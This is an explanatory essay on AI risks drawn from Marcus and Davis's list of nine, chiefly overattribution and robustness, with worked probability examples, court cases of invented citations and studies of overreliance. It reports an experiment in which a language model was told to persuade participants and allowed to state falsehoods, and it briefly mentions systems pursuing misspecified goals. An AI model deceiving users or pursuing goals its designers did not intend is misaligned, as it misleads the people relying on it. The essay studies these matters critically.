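# Nine risks of AI: overattribution, robustness failures, inflexible learning and data dredging

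## The list of nine risks and the machine learning terms it needs

*Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* is a 2019 book by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis about the shortcomings of artificial intelligence (AI) at the time. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who taught psychology at New York University and founded a machine learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. Davis is a professor of computer science at the same university. According to Long (2019), who interviewed him for the research group AI Impacts shortly before the book came out, Davis works on representing commonsense knowledge in computer programs. Commonsense knowledge consists of everyday facts that people seldom state, such as that a tipped cup spills.

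According to a summary by the book-guide publisher Shortform, Marcus and Davis argue that proponents of AI oversell it and that people who fear a machine takeover fear the wrong thing. They worry instead that people will cede power to unreliable systems, which make mistakes no person would make because they lack any comprehension of the real world. They object to the research field's having narrowed to "big data" and machine learning, not to AI itself. Davis also told Long he doubted that the risks from superintelligent AI, meaning machines far more capable than people, were substantial and tractable enough to deserve dedicated work. Most of the nine risks are therefore ordinary malfunctions and abuses.

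In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. The AI systems under discussion in 2019 were mostly of this kind, such as image classifiers, speech recognisers, translation programs, voice assistants and the perception software of driverless cars. Developers built most of them for a single type of task. Chatbots that answer questions on almost any subject reached the general public only when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It is an open question how much of a diagnosis made for the older systems applies to these chatbots.

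The table gives the nine risks in paraphrase.

| | Risk | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overattribution | People credit a machine with wider abilities than its performance on one task shows. |
| 2 | Lack of robustness | A system that works under familiar conditions fails when conditions change. |
| 3 | Dependence on the details of large training sets | A system needs very many examples, and its abilities hinge on exactly which ones it received. |
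| 4 | Blind data dredging | A system takes up whatever patterns its data contain and so perpetuates social bias. |
| 5 | Training on its own output | Material that a system produced earlier comes back to it as training data, errors included. |
| 6 | Gaming | Members of the public manipulate the data on which a system relies. |
| 7 | Bias amplified by feedback | Existing social bias grows as biased outputs feed into new data. |
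| 8 | Wrong goals | A system pursues the goal its designers wrote down, which is not the one they meant. |
| 9 | Deliberate misuse | People use AI on purpose to cause harm, often on a large scale. |

The count of nine comes from one pair of authors and is not a standard, so others could reasonably count differently. For example, they could combine training on a system's own output with amplified bias, since in both cases outputs are fed back in as data.

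### A classifier of skin photographs

Much of the list concerns how programs learn from data, and one example can introduce the vocabulary. Suppose a hospital wants a program that takes a photograph of a mole and estimates the probability that the mole is malignant. The staff collect 12,000 photographs, each with a biopsy result that supplies the correct answer, or label. They set aside 2,000 at random as the *test set*, which they will use after training to test how well the program performs. The other 10,000 are the *training set*, the examples from which the program will learn.

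The program itself is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. An image classifier typically has millions. Write θ for all the parameters together, x for a photograph (to the computer, a list of pixel values) and p = f(x; θ) for the probability that comes out. At the start the parameters are random and the outputs are worthless. To improve them the staff need a measure of how wrong an output is, and this measure is the *loss*. A common choice for yes-or-no questions is:

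- loss = −log p, if the mole is malignant
- loss = −log(1 − p), if the mole is benign

With natural logarithms, an output of 0.9 for a malignant mole gives a loss of about 0.11, while an output of 0.1 for the same mole, which is a confident error, gives a much higher loss of about 2.3.

Training then repeats three steps many thousands of times. The training software computes the average loss over a small batch of photographs, works out for each parameter whether a slight increase would raise or lower that average, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. None of these steps refers to cancer, skin or medicine, so the model can come to rely on any feature of the pictures that helps to lower the loss, whether or not a dermatologist would consider it relevant.

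A low loss on the training set is weak evidence that the program will classify new photographs well, because a network with millions of parameters can come close to memorising 10,000 photographs. The staff kept a test set for this reason. If the program classifies 1,800 of the 2,000 test photographs correctly, its accuracy on the test set is 90%. The standard error of that figure is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so the program's accuracy on further photographs of the same sort is probably within about 1.3 points of 90%.

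The inference depends on the new cases being "of the same sort". The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of cases from which the training examples came. Here it includes the hospital's mix of ages and skin tones, its cameras and lighting, and its doctors' habits in choosing which moles to photograph. Because the staff split the photographs at random, the test set comes from the same distribution, and the test result is a fair estimate for new cases that also come from it. The estimate is not guaranteed to hold for cases from anywhere else.

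As a hypothetical example of how large the gap can be, suppose the program is right on 92% of photographs of light skin and 72% of photographs of dark skin, and 90% of the hospital's patients have light skin. Overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.90, which matches the test. If a clinic where 60% of patients have dark skin adopts the program, accuracy there is 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.80. The error rate has doubled, although the program is the same. A hospital test set ten times as large would have narrowed the margin of error around 90%, but 90% would still have been the wrong estimate for the clinic.

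The hospital could have predicted this drop by reporting accuracy separately for each group. But if the clinic also uses a different camera, the figures of 92% and 72% may no longer hold, and somebody has to collect labelled photographs at the clinic and test again. A difference like this between the cases in training and the cases in use is called *distribution shift*.

Accuracy can also mislead even without shift. If one mole in ten is malignant, a program that always answers "benign" is 90% accurate but misses every cancer. Medical evaluations therefore usually report both the share of malignant cases that a test catches (its sensitivity) and the share of benign cases that it clears (its specificity).

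### From classifiers to language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from text by the same loop. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a network to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss is −log of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next, averaged over an enormous body of web pages, books and computer code. This stage is called *pretraining*. Developers usually follow it with further training on sample answers, on people's ratings of answers, and on problems whose solutions a program can check. The parameters stay fixed in ordinary use. A user writes a *prompt*, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

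The prompt thus does part of the job for which the hospital needed 10,000 labelled photographs. Many current models accept images, so a user can upload a picture of a mole and ask whether it looks malignant. The model may well answer even if nobody has measured its accuracy on patients like this one. Its training distribution is also much harder to describe than a hospital's, because developers seldom publish their training data in full. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a test question is new to the model or appeared word for word in pretraining.

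### Failure modes, hazards and harms

The word "risk" covers a good deal in this literature. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, follow the Society for Risk Analysis and define an AI risk as the possibility of "an unfortunate occurrence" associated with the development or deployment of AI. A definition that broad is useful for collecting risks. For explaining how a technical fault ends in an injury, it helps to keep separate three terms:

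- A *failure mode* is a particular way in which a system goes wrong. The classifier gives low scores to malignant moles on dark skin.
- A *hazard* is a situation that could injure someone. The clinic uses the scores, without a second check, to decide which patients see a dermatologist.
- A *harm* is the injury. A patient's melanoma goes untreated for a year.

A failure mode harms nobody if it occurs in a laboratory with no patients. The severity of any harm also depends on the setting. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another.

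By these definitions, the nine risks are of different kinds. Lack of robustness is a failure mode. Overattribution is a mistake that people make, and it creates a hazard when they rely on a system for work it cannot do. The social bias that a system perpetuates is already a harm to the people it disadvantages. Deliberate misuse requires no malfunction, because a fraudster benefits more from a tool that works. A falling error rate therefore doesn't mean that harm is falling. If a classifier's error rate halves but four times as many clinics use it, each for the same number of patients as before, the number of wrong results doubles.

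### The list beside later catalogues

Slattery and colleagues, a team centred on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out to collect the existing classifications of AI risk and reconcile them. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents, all but five of which appeared after 2020. They then sorted the risks into seven domains with 24 subdomains. The domains are:

- discrimination and toxicity
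- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Several of Marcus and Davis's risks fit clearly into this scheme. Lack of robustness almost exactly matches the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that perform unreliably under varying conditions. Wrong goals match the subdomain on AI that acts in conflict with human goals, and deliberate misuse covers a whole domain. Overattribution fits under "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes anthropomorphizing AI systems and having inappropriate expectations of them. Gaming fits more loosely under security vulnerabilities.

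Data dredging, dependence on training sets and training on a system's own output have no subdomain of their own because Slattery and colleagues built the 24 subdomains around hazards and harms. Marcus and Davis often name a mechanism instead, and one mechanism can fall under several subdomains. Bad patterns from data, for example, may lead to unfair discrimination, unequal performance across groups or unreliability. Slattery and colleagues also have a causal taxonomy, but it leaves out the technical process and records only whether a human or an AI system caused a risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment.

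None of the nine risks, in turn, is specifically about privacy, lost jobs, the concentration of power, environmental damage or weak regulation. Such omissions are common. The frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed covered 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 20. The list of nine is therefore best read as a selection that reflects what its authors knew and cared about.

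The repository contains no estimates of how likely or severe each risk is. Saeri and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the repository's, asked 272 experts from 37 countries for such estimates in a Delphi study, in which participants give anonymous ratings, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), using a five-year horizon. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

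If organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks, the risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics among developers and states, and weapons and cyberattacks, each with a mean of 3.49, followed by power centralization at 3.47 and false or misleading information at 3.44. Lack of capability or robustness therefore ranks sixth at best. It was also not among the five risks that participants chose most often when all of them could name three top concerns. Overreliance and unsafe use, the risk closest to overattribution, ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the top concerns.

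Robustness ranked low even though 127 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in capability and robustness, more than for any of the top five risks. The panel did not regard the risk as trivial, however. Even assuming pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Five risks stayed above 10%, while robustness fell between 5% and 10%.

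There are reasons to treat these numbers with some caution. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk without a track record in forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. Experts rated only their own areas, so comparing two risks also means comparing two groups of raters. The severity scale, which has a million deaths as a marker at the top, probably also favours risks that people can imagine causing mass harm over errors that injure people one at a time.

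The categories also overlap, which is relevant to Marcus and Davis. The definition of competitive dynamics mentions the release of "unsafe and error-prone systems", dangerous capabilities can cause mass harm through "failure in the AI system", and the false information category includes what a system generates inadvertently. An expert worried about unreliable AI could have expressed that worry under any of these headings, so robustness ranking outside the top five is weak evidence that the panel considered unreliability minor.

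## Overattribution: inferring human abilities from human-like performance

*Overattribution*, the first risk on Marcus and Davis's list, means inferring from a system's performance on one task that it has the wider abilities of a human who performs similarly. Suppose a chatbot writes a clear summary of a contract, and the reader concludes that it would also notice if the contract lacked an essential clause. A lawyer who wrote the same summary probably would notice, but the summary is little evidence that the chatbot would. Marcus calls people's tendency to overestimate AI the "gullibility gap", a phrase he discusses in *Episode 487* of the unSILOed Podcast.

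Overattribution is also called the "fundamental overattribution error", after the *fundamental attribution error* in social psychology, which the psychologist Lee Ross described in 1977. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), a study of how people judge artificial agents, describes Ross's error as the tendency to give too much weight to a person's character and too little to the situation when judging what the person does. For example, a customer who gets a curt reply from a cashier decides that the cashier is rude and overlooks that the cashier is in the tenth hour of a shift. People do much the same with machines. *A robot's sense-making of fallacies and rhetorical tropes* (2019) gives the example of a user who attributes a robot's good manners to its "personality".

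When a machine gives an impressive answer, people can overlook the situation that produced it, including the wording of the question, the number of similar questions in the training data, and how the answer reached them. If someone posts only a chatbot's best output from fifty attempts, readers don't see the other 49. *The 99th percentile illusion in AI*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, links this kind of selection to Ross's error and argues that people who see only the top outputs take them as evidence of reliable competence.

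The analogy is limited because the customer, though wrong about one cashier's temper, is right that cashiers have tempers. A person who overattributes may be wrong that the machine has any single trait, such as understanding contracts, that would produce both the summary and the warning about the missing clause.

### ELIZA

ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described in 1966, is the usual first example, partly because it was so simple that nobody disputes how little it could do. It imitated psychotherapists who follow Carl Rogers and repeat patients' statements back to them for further thought. The program searched each typed sentence for a keyword, applied a rule attached to that keyword, swapped the pronouns and fitted what remained into a template. With a rule for "I am", "I am worried about my son" could come back as "How long have you been worried about your son?", even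 though the program contained no information about sons or worry. If it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase inviting the user to continue.

*Anthropomorphism in AI* (Placani, 2024) recounts that people related to Joseph Weizenbaum's program as though it were a person. Weizenbaum wrote that very short exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This was a designer's observation, not a measurement, so it doesn't establish how many users reacted this way or whether they would have said that the program understood them. But it changed Weizenbaum's mind about his field. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) relates that he came to oppose projects that would substitute a computer for a human function involving "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love".

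The users were following a habit of inferring understanding from a fitting reply, which is reasonable among people because someone who answers a worry with a fitting question has nearly always understood it. Current chatbots trigger the same habit with far better text. Placani discusses a study in which health professionals compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 patients' questions. They rated 45% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, against fewer than 5% of the doctors'. Placani objects that calling a chatbot empathetic ascribes to it a human process of recognising and sharing feelings.

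The ratings are not mistaken if they concern only the text. A kind answer may comfort a patient whether a doctor or a chatbot wrote it. Overattribution begins when the patient expects the chatbot to act as a kind doctor usually would, for example by remembering the case next week or raising the alarm if the symptoms sound dangerous.

### The inference, with numbers

The reasoning in all these cases has the same form:

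1. The system does X.
2. People who do X can usually do Y.
3. So the system can do Y.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. The conclusion follows only if whatever connects X with Y in people also connects them in the system. In people, the connection often comes from how they acquire their abilities. A medical student can't memorise an answer to every question that might come up in the final examination, so the practical way to pass is to learn medicine, through years with textbooks, teachers and patients. A language model can absorb far more text than any student and has never examined a patient. It may pass in a different way, which may or may not give it Y.

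Overattribution is older than computers. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes Clever Hans, a horse in the early twentieth century that appeared to solve arithmetic problems. Because a person who answers sums correctly can count, many observers concluded that Hans could too. In fact, his owner was unconsciously giving him subtle cues to the right answer. Hans had a remarkable ability to read people, but it would have failed him whenever the questioner did not know the answer.

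Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the missing premise. Suppose that 20% of the candidates for a professional examination are competent, that 90% of the competent candidates pass, and that 5% of the others pass too. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a candidate who passed is competent is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22 ≈ 0.82.

Passing the examination raises the estimated probability that a candidate is competent from 20% to 82%, because competent candidates are 18 times as likely to pass as incompetent ones.

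Now suppose that a machine takes the examination, and that a machine of this type would pass 90% of the time whether or not it was competent at the job. The calculation becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.20.

The machine's score is identical to that of a good human candidate, but it carries no information about the machine's competence, so the estimate does not change. An examiner who reports 82% for the machine has applied the human figure of 5% to machines, for which it does not hold.

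The starting figure of 20% is questionable for a machine, since nobody has a population of similar machines of which a fifth are competent. But the conclusion does not depend on that figure, because if competent and incompetent machines pass at the same rate, a pass leaves any starting estimate unchanged. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. If an incompetent machine passes 45% of the time, a pass raises the estimate from 20% to 33%, so it is some evidence of competence, but much weaker evidence than most people would take it to be.

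An examiner seldom knows how often an incompetent machine would pass. She can try to lower that rate by writing new questions, since the old ones may be in the machine's training text, or by altering details so that a memorised answer is wrong. If these changes leave the competent machine's pass rate at 90% and cut the incompetent machine's to 15%, a pass puts the estimated chance that the machine is competent at 60%. The most direct method is to test Y itself, for instance by giving the machine real case files and having specialists judge the work.

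In psychology, *construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. That quality, or construct, is usually something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or clinical judgement, so test designers look for indirect evidence. For example, they check whether scores agree with other measures of the same quality and whether high scorers go on to do well in the job. This evidence comes from people, so a licensing examination can be a valid measure of competence in medical graduates but not in language models, even if the questions are the same. A developer who announces that a model has passed such an examination is reporting its performance on the test, but most readers take the announcement to mean that the model is competent. Supporting that conclusion requires a new validation with machines as the test-takers.

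People may be especially prone to skip this step when the task involves words or reasoning. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* notes that people may attribute other human qualities to machines because the machines perform well at logic and language. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any mathematician, yet few people expect it to prove theorems, perhaps because they have had decades to learn what calculators can't do. They have had much less time to learn this about chatbots, whose abilities change with each new model.

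*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues for calibrated descriptions that name specific capacities, an easy precaution against overattribution. For example, "It catches 85% of malignant moles in photographs from this hospital" is better than "It diagnoses skin cancer", which is shorter but encourages readers to assume the system can do everything else a dermatologist does.

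### Anthropomorphism, automation bias and hype

Overattribution overlaps with several better-known ideas, and the differences affect which remedy could work. Anthropomorphism is the ascription of human qualities, including feelings and intentions, to things that are not human. Placani treats it as a fallacy that can be a factual error, when the thing lacks the quality, or an inferential error, when the evidence does not support the ascription. Overattribution is close to her inferential error but concerns abilities. Someone who calls a robot vacuum cleaner friendly is anthropomorphizing it, but may not overestimate what it can do. An engineer who regards a chatbot as mere arithmetic can still overattribute if she assumes that a program that writes correct code will also notice when the specification is wrong. Warning her that the chatbot has no feelings would not correct that assumption.

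Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output over other evidence, even what the person can see directly. It is a behavior, not a belief like overattribution, so it can occur in people who understand the system well. For example, a tired nurse with an accurate opinion of a dosing program may still accept its figure because she doesn't have the ten minutes needed to check it. Adding another nurse to the shift might help, but teaching her more about the program would not.

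Hype, or public exaggeration, probably causes a good deal of overattribution. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) describes how technological development, media coverage, public perception and regulation influence one another to produce a shared picture of what a technology can do. She argues that when this picture is too favourable, the public is more likely to face harmful technology, and research narrows to fewer directions. Overattribution can also occur without hype, as it did with ELIZA's users, who formed their impressions by using the program.

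Most experiments in this area measure *overreliance*, or following a system's advice when it is wrong. Overreliance can be observed, unlike beliefs about ability, so the results are indirect evidence about overattribution. Experimenters have to rule out other reasons participants might have followed bad advice.

### Experiments on following wrong advice

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which people discussed questions with an adviser. In the first, 123 psychology undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, chosen to be difficult, and rated their confidence in each answer. Average accuracy was 49%, about what guessing would give.

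Each student then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes each, with GPT-4.5, a language model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could and allowed it to state falsehoods. The students knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the model argued against the student's original answer, whether it was right or wrong.

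In the fifth conversation, the model persuaded 95% of the students it had always advised correctly, 80% of those it had sometimes misled, and 61% of those it had misled all four times. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because they had chosen a question each student felt unsure about. Average confidence on these questions rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%.

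The 95% who followed the accurate adviser had good reason to, since a student who is guessing can sensibly trust an adviser that has been right four times in a row. Some of them ended up with a false answer because the experimenters had arranged for the adviser to change its behaviour. The 61% who followed the inaccurate adviser on the next question are harder to excuse. When a question has two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because students can pick the option it rejects. Students in this group had also noticed the errors. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how often the adviser said incorrect things at 5.6, compared with 3.0 in the group with the accurate adviser.

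In the second experiment, with 128 students, Jones and colleagues repeated the procedure but did not reveal the correct answers. The adviser's record now made no reliable difference. Across the series, people who received feedback followed a helpful model 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21%, while those who received none followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

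This pattern fits overattribution rather well, since people trusted the adviser when all it had done to earn that trust was write fluently. Two comparisons add some support, though neither is conclusive. Conversations persuaded people more than hints that only named an answer, and in the fourth experiment people followed language models 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. But a model that argues better than an undergraduate will persuade more people even if nobody holds any belief about its wider abilities. The setting was also unusually favourable to the model, since participants had little knowledge of their own to weigh against its advice, and few real chatbots are instructed to mislead their users.

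Experiments thus support feedback as one partial remedy, but it is often unavailable. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not already know, and that the outcome of financial or career advice may come years later and have many causes.

Researchers have tried simpler remedies, mostly changes to what appears on the screen. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates earlier studies that used general warnings, disclaimers, highlighting, explanations, links to sources and markers of the system's confidence. All such measures can change how much people trust a system without improving their sense of when to trust it.

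*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) illustrates this with a preregistered experiment that presented AI advice in more or less detail, including explanations in ordinary language. In one condition, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice. In another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the incorrect advice. Discernment can be measured as the rate of overriding wrong advice minus the rate of overriding right advice, which was about 12 percentage points in the first condition (43.8 − 32.2) and about 13 in the second (35.4 − 22.6). The second group agreed with the advice more often, but the two groups were almost equally poor at telling good advice from bad. Richer interfaces did not help participants make this distinction.

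### Drivers and Autopilot

Misplaced trust in an AI system can be fatal on the road. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be able to take over at any moment. A person who held a lane smoothly for an hour would almost certainly also avoid a barrier, so an hour of smooth steering can lead drivers to expect the same of Autopilot.

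In March 2018 a Tesla with Autopilot engaged steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the system's limitations and to the driver's failure to respond because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration investigated a much larger set of crashes and in 2024 found a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. By then Tesla had recalled about two million cars to strengthen the software's checks on driver attention, and the agency opened another inquiry into whether the recall was adequate.

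These investigations show that drivers relied too much on their cars more clearly than they show why. A driver who plays a game at the wheel may believe that the car can handle anything. Or he may know that it can't but have stopped paying attention after months without incident, which is closer to automation bias. The difference matters in practice because a clearer manual could correct the false belief, but a lapse in attention requires something like an attention monitor.

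### Invented citations in court

The largest public record of misplaced trust in chatbots comes from the courts. A language model can cite a case that does not exist, complete with parties, court, date and quotations. A lawyer who quotes a decision has normally read it, or read an account by someone who had. A reader who assumes the same of a chatbot will take the detail in an invented citation as evidence that the case is real.

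The landmark case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* summarises it along with many others. The plaintiff's lawyers had used ChatGPT because their legal research subscription gave them limited access to federal precedent. They then filed a submission citing at least six nonexistent decisions. When the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

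Such filings continued after three years of publicity. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case in which the judge found that 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself, and he filed more false citations after the court warned him. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she awarded almost $39,000 in fees and costs. His reliance on AI review was a second overattribution. A human colleague who reviews a brief three times will probably look up at least some of the cases, but an AI reviewer is not guaranteed to.

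Both judges found bad faith, however, which makes such cases harder to use as evidence of overattribution. In *Mata* the judge wrote of "acts of conscious avoidance". A lawyer who suspects that a citation is false and chooses not to check it has not overestimated the chatbot. Some invented citations stem from wrong beliefs about chatbots and others from haste or dishonesty, but nobody has measured the proportions.

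Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps the database behind most counts of court cases involving AI-generated falsehoods. He includes cases in which a court or tribunal explicitly found or implied that a party relied on such falsehoods, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. The database omits false citations that nobody noticed or that a court never discussed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin's page listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest figure, 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026.

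The total can only grow, so the rate is more informative. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to her article's date. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline. An earlier article, Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*, described the problem as accelerating, citing 574 US cases in the database from the first half of 2026 against 526 from all of 2025. Both accounts can be true, since the rate rose steeply up to the beginning of 2026 and has fallen since.

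The counts for recent quarters may still rise as Charlotin finds more cases. The 712 cases known in December and the 1,390 in Robert's quarterly figures add up to 2,102, which is 232 short of the total, so Charlotin has presumably added many older cases since December. The drop from the first quarter to the third is only about 19%, so late additions could shrink it noticeably.

Charlotin does not consider invented citations a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. That is a fair judgement if the comparison is with the number of documents that courts receive. But we don't know how many filings involve AI, so nobody can calculate the error rate per use. Legal Reader reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict in which 60% of the US cases involved people who represented themselves, and who may have lacked both a lawyer's access to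 case law and the training to check it.

One technical remedy for invented citations is *retrieval*, in which software searches a database of real documents and the model writes an answer from the results. This makes answers easier to trace to a source, and vendors have built legal research products on it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found that such products still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. A model can also cite a real case for a false statement. In LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations.

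Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors are harder to catch by casual checking. Suppose a lawyer looks up three of the 30 citations in a brief. If 20% of a tool's citations are invented, and errors are independent, the chance that she finds at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. If only 1% are invented, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99³, or 3%, but the brief still has a 26% chance of containing at least one fake (1 − 0.99³⁰). Three clean results would reassure most people, but they would be poor evidence that the whole brief was sound. Courts insist that lawyers check every citation, regardless of how reliable anyone thinks the tool is.

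### The intentional stance

Some philosophers would object that treating a machine as if it had a mind is often the best way to predict what it will do. Daniel Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. It means treating the system as having the beliefs and goals it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to achieve those goals. His standard example was a chess computer. Nobody can predict its next move from the state of its circuits, and few people could do so from its program, but a competent player often can by assuming that the computer wants to win and working out its best move.

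The objection is a good reason not to ban all mental language, but it doesn't justify overattribution, because the stance is useful for its predictions, and these can fail. "It wants to win" predicts the chess computer's moves, but not that the computer will distract its opponent or ask for a rematch, as a person who wanted to win might. Similarly, "the chatbot knows this area of law" may predict its answers on famous cases but fail on obscure ones. Dennett's approach suggests ascribing an ability only as far as the ascription has predicted correctly, and testing before going further.

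Placani takes the stricter view that ascribing human-like agency to current AI is a mistake, because such agency requires mental states that we cannot plausibly attribute to these systems. Dennett would have disputed that having mental states involves anything beyond the success of the intentional stance. This disagreement does not affect whether a lawyer should check a citation before trusting it.

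### Underattribution

Observers can also make the opposite mistake. They see a machine fail at X, recall that people who fail at X usually cannot do Y, and conclude that the machine cannot do Y. In the examination example, a human candidate who fails has a probability of only 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.76), or about 3%, of being competent. But if a machine fails for reasons unrelated to the job, its failure is as uninformative about its competence as the other machine's pass. For example, chatbots had trouble counting the letters in a word. An adult who cannot count the letters in "strawberry" is unlikely to be a good programmer, but a language model receives text as tokens, so its difficulty with individual letters was weak evidence about its programming ability.

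Reports of failures also go out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend for each finding to estimate how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026, and classed the finding as expired if a fifth or less was left. They found that 22 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger.

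The expired findings included letter counting and fabricated references. In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder found that 55% of the citations in short literature reviews by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to two recent models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fabricated citations were rare, although some other models still produced them. A reader who relied on the 2023 figure today would badly underestimate the better systems. The result is consistent with Charlotin's explanation for the falling number of court cases.

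The expired findings were mostly failures of capability, while those that persisted or strengthened mostly concerned preferences and judgement, such as models' tendency to favour their own output when they act as judges. The problem of false statements in specialised fields had lessened but remained. These results therefore do not imply that all known faults are about to disappear. The 44% describes 50 widely cited findings, not a random sample of published research or everything that people believe about chatbots.

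*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports on a survey of public attitudes. It treats both overestimating and underestimating AI systems as risks, and it separates agency, roughly the capacity to act, from experience, the capacity to feel. People who underestimate a system's agency may leave a useful tool unused. Something similar happened on a small scale in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where over two thirds of participants' overrides rejected correct advice. Underestimation can also be dangerous, because people who think a system can't act unpredictably may not take the precautions needed to restrict it.

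## Robustness: why accuracy falls when conditions change

A user may know how well a system performs in one setting and still misjudge it in another. *Robustness* is how well a system keeps performing when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not matter, or that it should cope with. A new camera should not affect a program that detects pedestrians. Darkness makes the task harder, but a car that drives at night has to cope with it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim of robustness research as systems that endure extreme, unusual or adversarial events. In adversarial events, somebody alters the input on purpose.

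Average accuracy can hide a lack of robustness, as with the skin classifier that did worse at a clinic with different patients. Suppose a pedestrian detector is right on 98% of daytime images and 70% of night images. If 5% of the images are taken at night, its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 96.6%. If half are, its accuracy falls to 84% and its error rate rises almost fivefold, from 3.4% to 16%. A second detector that is right on 90% of both day and night images would be less accurate than the first when 5% of images are taken at night, but more accurate once night images make up more than about 29% of the total.

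Reliability, meaning giving the same result on repeated attempts, is different from robustness. An ordinary image classifier can be perfectly reliable without being robust, because it computes the same formula every time. If it misses a pedestrian in a night image, it will miss her every time it processes that image. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so they can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. If a chatbot is right on 90% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of five correct answers in a row is 59%.

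### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write x for an input, y for the correct answer, and P(x, y) for the probability of meeting that combination. There are two ways to split this joint distribution:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

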